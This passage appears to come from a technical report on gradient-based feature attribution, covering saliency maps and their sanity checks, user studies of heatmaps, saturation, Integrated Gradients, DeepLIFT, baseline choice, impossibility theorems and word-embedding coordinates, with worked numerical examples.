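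Smoothing also has drawbacks. The average describes a neighbourhood of the image instead of the image itself, and some of the noisy copies are not valid images. For example, adding noise can make a white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that such values add noise to almost every SmoothGrad result, making up as much as 12.62%. SmoothGrad also produces one number per input, so its output is as long as the original gradient.

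### Drawing the gradient as a picture

The main reply to the objection about length is that people can view an image gradient as a picture instead of reading it as a list. Each entry is drawn as a dot at its pixel's position, and people can take in the resulting shapes at a glance. Forty neighbouring dots can form what memory researchers call a chunk, such as a pen stroke.

Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. They drew each explanation, which has 256 numbers, as a small grey image with negative entries in black and positive ones in white. In one example, the dark areas show the strokes that a two would need to become an eight. Another example is a dash that someone had put among the twos by mistake, and its picture shows which parts to add and which to remove.

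Baehrens and colleagues also changed the digits step by step in the direction of the explanation. Some twos turned into eights, but others did not, and the pictures were less distinct for digits outside the training set. The researchers interpreted the pictures themselves and did not test whether other people could.

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient to make saliency maps of photographs, which show how strongly each pixel affects the class score. For each pixel, they dropped the signs of the gradient's three colour entries and kept only the largest. This reduces the 150,528 numbers for a 224 by 224 image to 50,176, but the viewer can no longer tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

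The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although they had trained the network only on image labels. The method failed on 46.4% of the images, even with five guesses for each. The winning system, which had learned from marked locations, failed on 29.9%. But a box around a dog doesn't show whether the network recognised it by its ears or its fur.

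The same gradient can also produce quite different pictures, depending on how someone chooses to turn its numbers into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme values can leave the rest of a map almost black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. Removing the signs gave clearer pictures for photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background has negative entries where a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. The signs were informative, however, for white handwritten digits on black.

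The picture also depends on the features having a natural arrangement. A lender whose model uses 10,000 features could show them as coloured squares in a grid, but neighbouring squares would be unrelated, so no shape would appear.

### Maps that survive scrambling the network

Researchers have also made maps clearer by changing the backward pass. Guided Backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, though it often failed on images with a uniform background.

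Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until none of the learned weights were left. An explanation of the trained network should change substantially as its weights are replaced.

When researchers scrambled parts of a network, its plain gradients changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients to combine the patterns detected by the last convolutional layer into a coarse heatmap. The maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Someone using these maps to look for a fault in the network would see the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything.

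For integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more layers were randomized. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a reference image, so the bird appears in the map even when the gradient is meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues found several of the maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

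In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the handwritten digits.

These results count against the reply that pictures solve the problem. The plain gradient passed both tests but looks noisy, while the sharpest maps were the least sensitive to the model. A viewer who prefers a map with clean outlines may therefore be choosing one that shows the input instead of explaining the network.

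Later work supports part of this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the scrambling test and found that all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified during the backward pass respond to it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared networks trained on different objects. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this modified test by highlighting the relevant object. The outcome thus depends on the images and the task, so a failure on ordinary photographs doesn't prove that a method is always insensitive to the model.

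### Whether heatmaps help people predict a model

A map that depends on the model may still not help the person looking at it. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran a version of the forward simulation test with 64 participants, who had to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar images and the network's results on them, both correct and incorrect. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph in question, so the map could not give away the answer.

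The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the network's output backwards through its layers according to set rules. In pilot studies, most people had preferred LRP's outlines to the image patches that LIME highlights.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer per 14 photographs. Confidence was similar in all groups.

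Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% when the network was right, 46.9% when it detected an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one. The last two figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, as are the slightly higher ones in the paper's conclusion (49.2% and 43.8%). People expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9% of the time.

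The maps affected what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network was using, 83.9% of those named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or a tail, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map can't mark a general property such as contrast or lighting, so it may draw attention away from the real cause of an error. A map also doesn't show how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden.

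Heatmaps may work better when a model has one obvious flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People rightly trusted it less after seeing the patches LIME highlighted for ten of the classifier's predictions, two of which were wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues question whether this result would hold for a network with many classes and no such simple bias.

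In a larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much each method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios. They conclude that refining attribution methods is not enough and that people also need other kinds of information.

*HIVE* (2021) tested whether people can use GradCAM and three other visual explanation methods to recognise a model's mistakes. In studies with nearly 1,000 participants, the explanations made people trust even incorrect predictions, and people could not use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

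These studies mostly tested maps more polished than the plain gradient. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) did use plain gradients, taken from networks trained in three different ways. Each of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw 60 maps and rated whether each map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings can't establish that anyone understood the network better, because Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations improve people's predictions.

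Even the choice of colours can affect how people experience a heatmap. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose a model called CUE, which divides understanding an explanation into perceiving, comprehending and interpreting it. They asked 455 people online to judge from heatmaps whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. Each person saw 16 images with maps from LRP, GradCAM or LIME, in three colour schemes.

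Average accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, although participants reported an average confidence of 73%. Everyone saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether heatmaps helped or hurt accuracy. Labarta and colleagues report no significant effect of colour on accuracy, but the tests they list compare people with and without visual impairments, not one colour scheme with another.

The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, were about as accurate as the others, but they felt less confident and found the task more effortful. The gaps in confidence, effort and perceived efficiency were all larger with Cividis, a colour scheme designed for people with colour vision deficiency, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scheme. Labarta and colleagues had expected Cividis to narrow these gaps.

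## Why gradient coefficients shrink when a model is confident

When a model is confident in a prediction, the gradient is close to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues object that someone reading the numbers might then conclude that no feature matters. A heatmap can hide this problem. Programs that draw heatmaps usually scale the colours to the largest entries, so the picture stays the same if every entry becomes a hundred times smaller.

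### The gradient of a probability

In the loan example, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = x₁ − 2x₂ is the logit, a model's raw score for a class. With two classes, the logit equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

By the chain rule, the rate at which p changes with a feature is the rate at which p changes with z, times the rate at which z changes with the feature. Differentiating p gives

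dp/dz = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p)

and therefore

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇z

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A feature with a weight of 2 in the logit has these coefficients:

| Probability p | p(1 − p) | Coefficient in the gradient of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

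The same factor multiplies every entry in the gradient, so their relative sizes don't change. For an applicant with an income of €120,000 and debts of €10,000, z = 10, p is about 0.99995 and the gradient is (0.000045, −0.000091). Debt still counts twice as much as income. But a screen that shows two decimal places would display 0.00 for both, and a clerk might think the applicant's income barely affected the prediction.

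Rounding can also erase the order of the features. In the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, p rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17. A program that multiplies by p(1 − p) will then return zero for every feature.

### More than two classes

With several classes, a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

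The chain rule now gives

∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σₖ pₖ ∇zₖ)

or, after separating class c from its rivals,

∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c) (∇z_c − Σ qₖ ∇zₖ), summing over the other classes, with qₖ = pₖ / (1 − p_c)

Here, qₖ is class k's share of the probability not assigned to class c. The factor p_c(1 − p_c) shrinks the vector as before. The vector can also point in a different direction from ∇z_c, because the formula subtracts the other classes' gradients.

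Suppose an image classifier gives wolves a score of 3x₁ + x₂, huskies 3x₁ and cats 0, where x₁ measures how pointed the ears are and x₂ how much snow is in the picture. For a photograph with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2.2, the probability is about 0.9 for a wolf, 0.1 for a husky and almost 0 for a cat. The gradient of the wolf's logit is (3, 1), which gives the ears three times as much weight as the snow. The gradient of the wolf's probability is about 0.09 × ((3, 1) − (3, 0)) = (0, 0.09). The ears get almost no weight here because pointier ears raise the husky's score just as much as the wolf's. The logit gradient helps explain why the wolf scored highly, but a reader who wants to know why the answer was a wolf and not a husky needs the gradient of the probability.

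### Saturation inside the model

An output is saturated when it no longer responds to small changes in the input. The final sigmoid or softmax can saturate, but so can a unit deeper in the model, and then the ranking disappears too. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network. For inputs that aren't negative, it computes

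f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

A lender might use such a function to award one point for security to anyone who owns a home (x₁ = 1) or has a guarantor (x₂ = 1). For an applicant with both, the sum is 2 and f = 1. A small change in either input leaves the sum above 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). A third feature that the model ignores would also have an entry of zero, and rescaling the gradient would not distinguish it from the two features that earned the point.

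Removing the features one at a time doesn't help, because the applicant loses her point only if both the house and the guarantor are removed. LIME hides several parts of the input at once, so it can reveal such a pair. But Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that LIME's altered copies of the input aren't guaranteed to leave the flat region.

A gradient can understate a feature's effect even where the function is only nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that matches f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Multiplying the slope by the input, as some methods do, would credit the feature with about a thirtieth of its effect.

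### At the centre of a class

Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged another way for the gradient to vanish. They drew three clusters of points side by side, with the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other. Only the horizontal coordinate matters for the classification. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at that cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero, just as the ground is level at the top of a hill.

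They suggested looking at the second derivatives, which measure how the slope itself changes. Where the gradient is zero, a small step ε changes the probability by about

½ εᵀHε

where H, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives. If the probability near the centre is e^(−x₁²), its second derivative along x₁ is −2, and a step of 0.1 to the left or right lowers the probability by about 0.01. A vertical step changes nothing. The Hessian therefore identifies the horizontal axis as the relevant one, but it gives no direction, since going either way leads to the other class.

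In a flat region, the first and second derivatives are both zero, and Baehrens and colleagues concede that neither gives a meaningful explanation there. For classifiers that they approximate with a smooth model, they recommend smoothing that model more heavily, which can recover the coarse structure for points not too far from a class boundary.

The Hessian is less useful for networks built from ReLU units. Their logits are made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. At the input (1, 1) in the example about the lender's security, both the gradient and the Hessian are zero.

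### Explaining the logit instead

The simplest remedy for a saturated output is to explain the logit rather than the probability, which removes the factor p(1 − p) from the gradient. For the lender's classifier, the gradient is then (1, −2) for every applicant, however confident the prediction. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps also used the gradient of a class score.

However, logits are less familiar than probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. For the applicant with z = 10, another €10,000 of income would raise the odds of repayment from about 22,000 to 1 to about 60,000 to 1, but the probability would rise by only 0.00003. A reader who saw only the logit gradient could easily overestimate how much the extra income would improve the applicant's chance of repaying.

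Some analyses of language models explain the logarithm of the probability, but this only partly solves the problem. With two classes, the gradient of log p is (1 − p)∇z, so a weight of 2 still shrinks to 0.02 when p = 0.99.

With several classes, a single logit can also be misleading, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a feature's average contribution over all classes. In the wolf example, the average of the three logit gradients is (2, 1/3), so the wolf's (3, 1) becomes (1, 2/3). The ears still come first, because the average weights cats and huskies equally, even though the model gave cats almost no probability. Subtracting only the husky's gradient gives (0, 1), which removes the ears from the explanation. The result depends on which classes the explanation's writer chooses to compare.

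None of this helps with saturation inside the model. If the lender's logit contained the term 5 × min(1, x₁ + x₂), that term's gradient would still be zero for an applicant with both a house and a guarantor. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) makes the same point about logit gradients in general, using a ReLU network with one input.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues start from a requirement that they call sensitivity. If changing one feature from a baseline, or reference value, changes the output, that feature must receive a non-zero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule in flat regions. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients at all the points on a straight line from the baseline to the input:

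IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

On the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) equals min(1, 2α) at each point (α, α). Both gradient entries are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5. Each input moves by 1, so its score is also 0.5. A third input that the model ignores gets a score of 0.

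The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. The plain gradient lacks this property, called completeness, and people can also use it to check the arithmetic. Programs approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. With 25 steps in this example, 12 of the gradients are non-zero, so each input gets 0.48 and the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps if the total is too far off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought it within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

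If the method takes only one step, at the input itself, it becomes the gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline, and the scores fall back to zero. This shortcut has gone by several names, including gradient times input and, in research on the internals of language models, attribution patching (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026).

Integrated Gradients also stops the scores from vanishing when the final sigmoid saturates. If the baseline is a person with no income and no debts, the probability rises from 0.5 for the baseline to almost 1 for the applicant with an income of €120,000 and debts of €10,000. The method divides this increase into 0.6 for income and −0.1 for debt.

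The total is still limited because a probability can't exceed 1. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which the logit is x₁ + x₂ and both inputs have a reference value of 0. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, x₁ receives the whole increase of 0.5. If both are 100, each receives 0.25, so x₁'s score halves even though x₁ has doubled. To avoid this, they recommend explaining the logit instead of the probability.

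Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to choose their method because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. They also argued that the axioms single out their method among those that follow a path from the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers four other sets of conditions that do single out the method.

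### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar and colleagues, solves the same problem with one backward pass. It runs the network on a reference input and on the actual input, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. In the backward pass, it replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input.

The network for min(1, x₁ + x₂) has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and outputs 1 − h. From the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the total entering the hidden unit falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and the unit's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The unit's slope at (1, 1) is zero, but the ratio of its output change to its input change is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. Multiplying along the route from x₁ to the output gives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, the same score as Integrated Gradients.

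The two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks whose outputs are the same for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's ratio rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network, and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it depends only on the function and not on how the units compute it. The difference in DeepLIFT's scores comes from the networks' internal structure, so it is of little use to a reader who wants to know how the output depends on the input.

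Shrikumar and colleagues, in turn, criticize Integrated Gradients for giving all the credit to the smaller input of min(x₁, x₂) when the baseline is (0, 0), although the output would be zero if either input were zero. They added a rule to DeepLIFT that handles positive and negative contributions separately and divides the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, discussing another method that divides the credit this way, call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

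Shrikumar and colleagues tested the methods by erasing up to 20% of the pixels in handwritten digits to turn one digit into another. DeepLIFT with the additional rule worked best. Integrated Gradients did about as well as the gradient times the input, which the researchers took as a sign that saturation is uncommon with these images. In a simulation with DNA sequences, where one label required two patterns together, these two methods sometimes missed one of the patterns.

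| What the method explains | Saturated sigmoid or softmax | Flat region inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit | Restores the scale | No help |
| Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT on the probability | Scores no longer vanish, but share a limited total | Recovers the features if the baseline lies outside the flat region |
| Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT on the logit | Restores the scale | Recovers the features if the baseline lies outside the flat region |

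### Choosing the baseline

Both methods explain a difference, so the scores depend on what the input differs from. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives:

| Baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last baseline already earns the full point, so there is no difference left to explain.

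Changing the baseline can even change the sign of a score. Against a baseline with no income and no debts, the high-income applicant's €10,000 of debt scored −0.1. The report's first applicant, who earns €40,000 and owes €20,000, also has a probability of 0.5, so using him as the baseline leaves the total the same. But income now gets 0.4 and debt gets +0.1, because she owes less than he does. Both explanations are correct, but someone who sees only "debt: +0.1" might think that borrowing had helped her.

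Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's score is near zero, such as a black image. But black pixels then get no credit, as with the product of gradient and input. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that this happens even when the black region contributes to the prediction. Expected Gradients avoids relying on a single baseline by averaging the attribution scores over many, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that an adapted form of completeness still holds. The reader then has to interpret each attribution score as a comparison with a population of inputs.

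For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace every word embedding with zeros. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input but argue it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on complete, linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

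The problem already appears with one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x after that

Both models, f and g, output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g, which nobody could tell from the score. The plain gradient does show the direction, since it is 1 for f and −1 for g.

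The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone wants to distinguish between two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling. If the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood and the class of possible models is rich enough, no test based only on the scores can do better than random guessing. In symbols,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

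where sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test correctly identifies each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all the models that fit. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score, by adjusting what the model does further away.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises the result as showing that linear models cannot capture complex models with many pieces. The result is stronger than that, because g has only two pieces. The theorem's main limitation is that it covers only the worst case, and training might never produce models like g.

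Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested how well attribution methods could show whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with the baseline set to each feature's minimum than with it set to zero, but often still did no better than guessing.

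These tests measure how the model responds near the input, so they don't show that Integrated Gradients divides the difference from the baseline incorrectly. Someone who wants to know what set this applicant apart from a reference applicant can still use the scores, as long as they don't read them as advice about what to change.

When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of the features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. Choosing a better baseline wouldn't solve this problem.

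### What a near-zero gradient gets right

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The near-zero entries for the applicant with a probability of 0.99995 are therefore correct, and they are useful because they show that earning or owing another €1,000 would make practically no difference to her probability.

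But the small coefficients don't explain why the model is confident about an applicant. That requires comparing the applicant with others about whom the model is less confident, and the gradient contains no information about them. The same problem arises for an applicant with a probability near zero. His gradient correctly shows that a small raise won't help, but not whether a large one would.

For a specific question of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect whether a small change in a group of ten pixels affects the output, with a test that catches over 90% of real effects without false alarms. This estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

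### Saturation in language models

Language models use softmax functions in their attention layers as well as at the output. An attention softmax turns scores into weights that determine how much information each word takes from earlier words. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives the rate at which the weight pₛ changes with the score zⱼ as pₛ(1 − pₛ) when j and s are the same word, and −pₛpⱼ when they aren't. When one word has nearly all the weight, both rates are close to zero.

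Suppose two earlier words have attention scores of 10 and 0, so the first has a weight of 0.99995. Lowering its score to 0 would reduce the weight to 0.5. The gradient predicts a reduction of only 0.0005.

This matters when researchers look for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. The most reliable method is activation patching, which replaces one part's value with its value from another input and runs the model again. Doing this for every part takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one gradient. *AtP* (2024) found that saturated attention makes attribution patching miss many parts that matter, especially the queries and keys, the vectors used to compute attention scores. In the paper, recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model greatly reduced the number of missed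 parts.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead applies Integrated Gradients to the softmax, using 64 steps. The path starts with all the scores at zero, which gives every word equal weight. This baseline is more natural than most because the layer could actually produce equal attention.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the shortcut's error to how the rest of the network responds to a change. The curvature of the patched unit itself had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network, and using it to correct the estimates produced errors of more than 750%, worse than making no correction.

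They use the whole network's Hessian instead, adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is the change in the patched value. Baehrens and colleagues proposed the same second-order term for the centre of a class. It has the same weakness, since both the estimate and the correction are zero in a perfectly flat region. Splitting the change into several steps helps, because later steps can reach the sloped region. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), going from (1, 1) to (0, 0) in five steps would recover 0.8 of the true change of 1.

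On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang estimate that Integrated Gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor at that scale. On smaller models, their method matched or exceeded the accuracy of Integrated Gradients with less computation.

Recent papers disagree about using Integrated Gradients to score the words of a prompt. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models' outputs, found Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared, both for text-only models and for models that also process images. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that the method performs poorly for large language models. In that paper's example, Integrated Gradients gave too much weight to early words and obscured the decisive one, "Columbia".

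*Jacobian Scopes* attributes this to the path from an all-zero baseline. Near the start of the path, the inputs are unlike anything in the model's training, yet the gradients there are large enough to dominate the total. This explanation is plausible, but a single example can't show how often this happens. The settings also matter. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) cites a range of 20 to 1,000 steps for transformers, the usual design for language models, and warns that scores are reliable only with an appropriate baseline.

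## When the model's features mean nothing to the reader

Methods such as Integrated Gradients can restore scores that have shrunk to almost nothing, but they still score the model's features. This works for the lender's classifier, because a borrower knows what income and debt are. Text models, however, usually take word embeddings as features. If an explanation gives a score of −0.3 to coordinate 147 of the embedding for "dull" in a film review, the reader can't tell what influenced the model's output, even if the score is accurate.

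### How a word becomes a list of numbers

A neural network can only calculate with numbers, so it looks up each word in a table that has a row of numbers for every word in its vocabulary. The network then works with that row, called the word's embedding, instead of the word.

The numbers in an embedding come from training. Word2vec, a widely used program for producing embeddings, starts by giving every word two lists of random numbers, a word vector and a context vector, and then adjusts them using a large collection of text. If "doctor" often occurs near "hospital", training raises the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) of the word vector for "doctor" and the context vector for "hospital". Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "nurse", therefore end up with similar word vectors, which serve as the embeddings.

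No step in this process gives individual coordinates a meaning. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) looked at the coordinates with the largest absolute values for "mathematics" in GloVe, another popular set of embeddings. On one of them, the most extreme words were "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". On another, they were "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational". This second coordinate was also among the strongest for "remote".

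As Subramanian and colleagues stress, the embeddings as a whole capture meaning, since similar words lie close together. But *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) notes that the information about a category of words may be concentrated in a few coordinates or spread across many.

### Coordinates can be arbitrary

Suppose a film review classifier multiplies each word's embedding by a list of weights and adds up the results. A positive total means a favourable review. The embedding of "superb" is (1, 0) and the weights are (2, 0), so the two coordinates contribute 1 × 2 = 2 and 0 × 0 = 0, for a total of 2.

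Now rotate both lists by 45 degrees. The embedding becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the weights become (1.41, 1.41). Each coordinate contributes 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, and the total is still 2. The first version suggests that only one coordinate matters and the second that both matter equally, yet the classifier gives every review the same score as before. This holds for any rotation Q, because

(Qw) · (Qe) = wᵀQᵀQe = w · e

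where w stands for the weights and e for the embedding. A deep network has the same freedom if its first layer computes weighted sums of the coordinates, since that layer's weights can absorb the rotation.

Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, explains that training word2vec and similar programs leaves this choice open. The training objective depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so infinitely many pairs of tables fit the text equally well. Random starting values help determine which pair a program reaches. If two training runs produce nearly the same similarities between words, their embeddings will generally differ by little more than a rotation or reflection. Coordinate 147 in one run can then be a mixture of many coordinates in the other.

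Zobnin trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia and listed the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest on each coordinate. The two models' lists matched much better after he rotated both to their principal axes, the directions in which the embeddings are most spread out. This worked only for the earlier axes. The later ones had such similar spreads that the data did not clearly determine their directions.

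Some embedding methods do favour particular coordinates. Older embeddings built from tables of word counts often use the principal axes from the start, and others allow no negative numbers, which rules out most rotations. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) describes a training method that aligns coordinates with concepts chosen in advance.

A network's design can have a similar effect. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. So a model that applies ReLU to its coordinates depends on where the axes lie. Training with an algorithm such as Adam also depends on the axes, because Adam adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately. But a person may still be unable to interpret a coordinate that is important in the model.

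### One score per word

An explanation can avoid single coordinates by combining their scores into one score per word. One way is to multiply each coordinate of the embedding by its gradient entry and add the products:

s = Σⱼ eⱼ × ∂F/∂eⱼ

Another is to take the length of the gradient:

‖g‖ = √(Σⱼ (∂F/∂eⱼ)²)

Here, F is the model's output, e is the word's embedding and g is the gradient with respect to that embedding. In the film example, the gradient for every word is simply the list of weights, (2, 0). Adding two more words gives:

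| Word | Embedding | Coordinate scores | Coordinate scores after rotation | Sum | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| film | (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | −1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| dull | (−1, 0) | −2 and 0 | −1 and −1 | −2 | 2 |

The rotation changes the coordinate scores but neither of the word scores, because rotations preserve dot products and lengths.

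The gradient's length has no sign, so it can't distinguish "superb" from "dull". In this classifier, "film" has the same gradient as those two words, so the length can't distinguish them from "film" either, although "film" has no effect on the total. In a deep network, the gradient usually differs from word to word. Its length then shows how strongly the output responds to changes in a word's embedding, but not whether the word counted for or against the prediction.

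The sum keeps the sign, but it depends on where zero is in the embedding space. Suppose a programmer adds (1, 0) to every embedding and, for two-word reviews, subtracts 4 from the total to compensate. The classifier's outputs stay the same, but the scores for "superb", "film" and "dull" become 4, 2 and 0, and a reader would think that "dull" had no effect. Multiplying by the embedding amounts to comparing the word with a list of zeros, so the result depends on a baseline, as with Integrated Gradients.

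Both scores also rely on a gradient that describes changes no writer could make. Moving "superb" from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0) usually leads to a point that corresponds to no word. A reader is more likely to wonder about the effect of writing "dull" instead, which is a much larger change. For the review "superb film", the total is 2, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.88 that the review is favourable. A linear estimate from the gradient of the probability gives about 0.46 for "dull film", but the actual probability is 0.12.

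A single score per word also leaves out information. It can show that "remote" affected a prediction, but not whether the model associated the word with distant villages or with television controls. Scores for each coordinate could show the difference if people knew what the coordinates stood for.

### Looking for the odd word out

Researchers use the word-intrusion test to check whether a coordinate has a recognisable theme. Chang and colleagues introduced the test in 2009 for another kind of text model. Researchers take the four or five words with the highest values on the coordinate, add an intruder with a low value, and ask people which word doesn't belong. People should find the intruder easily if the other words have something in common.

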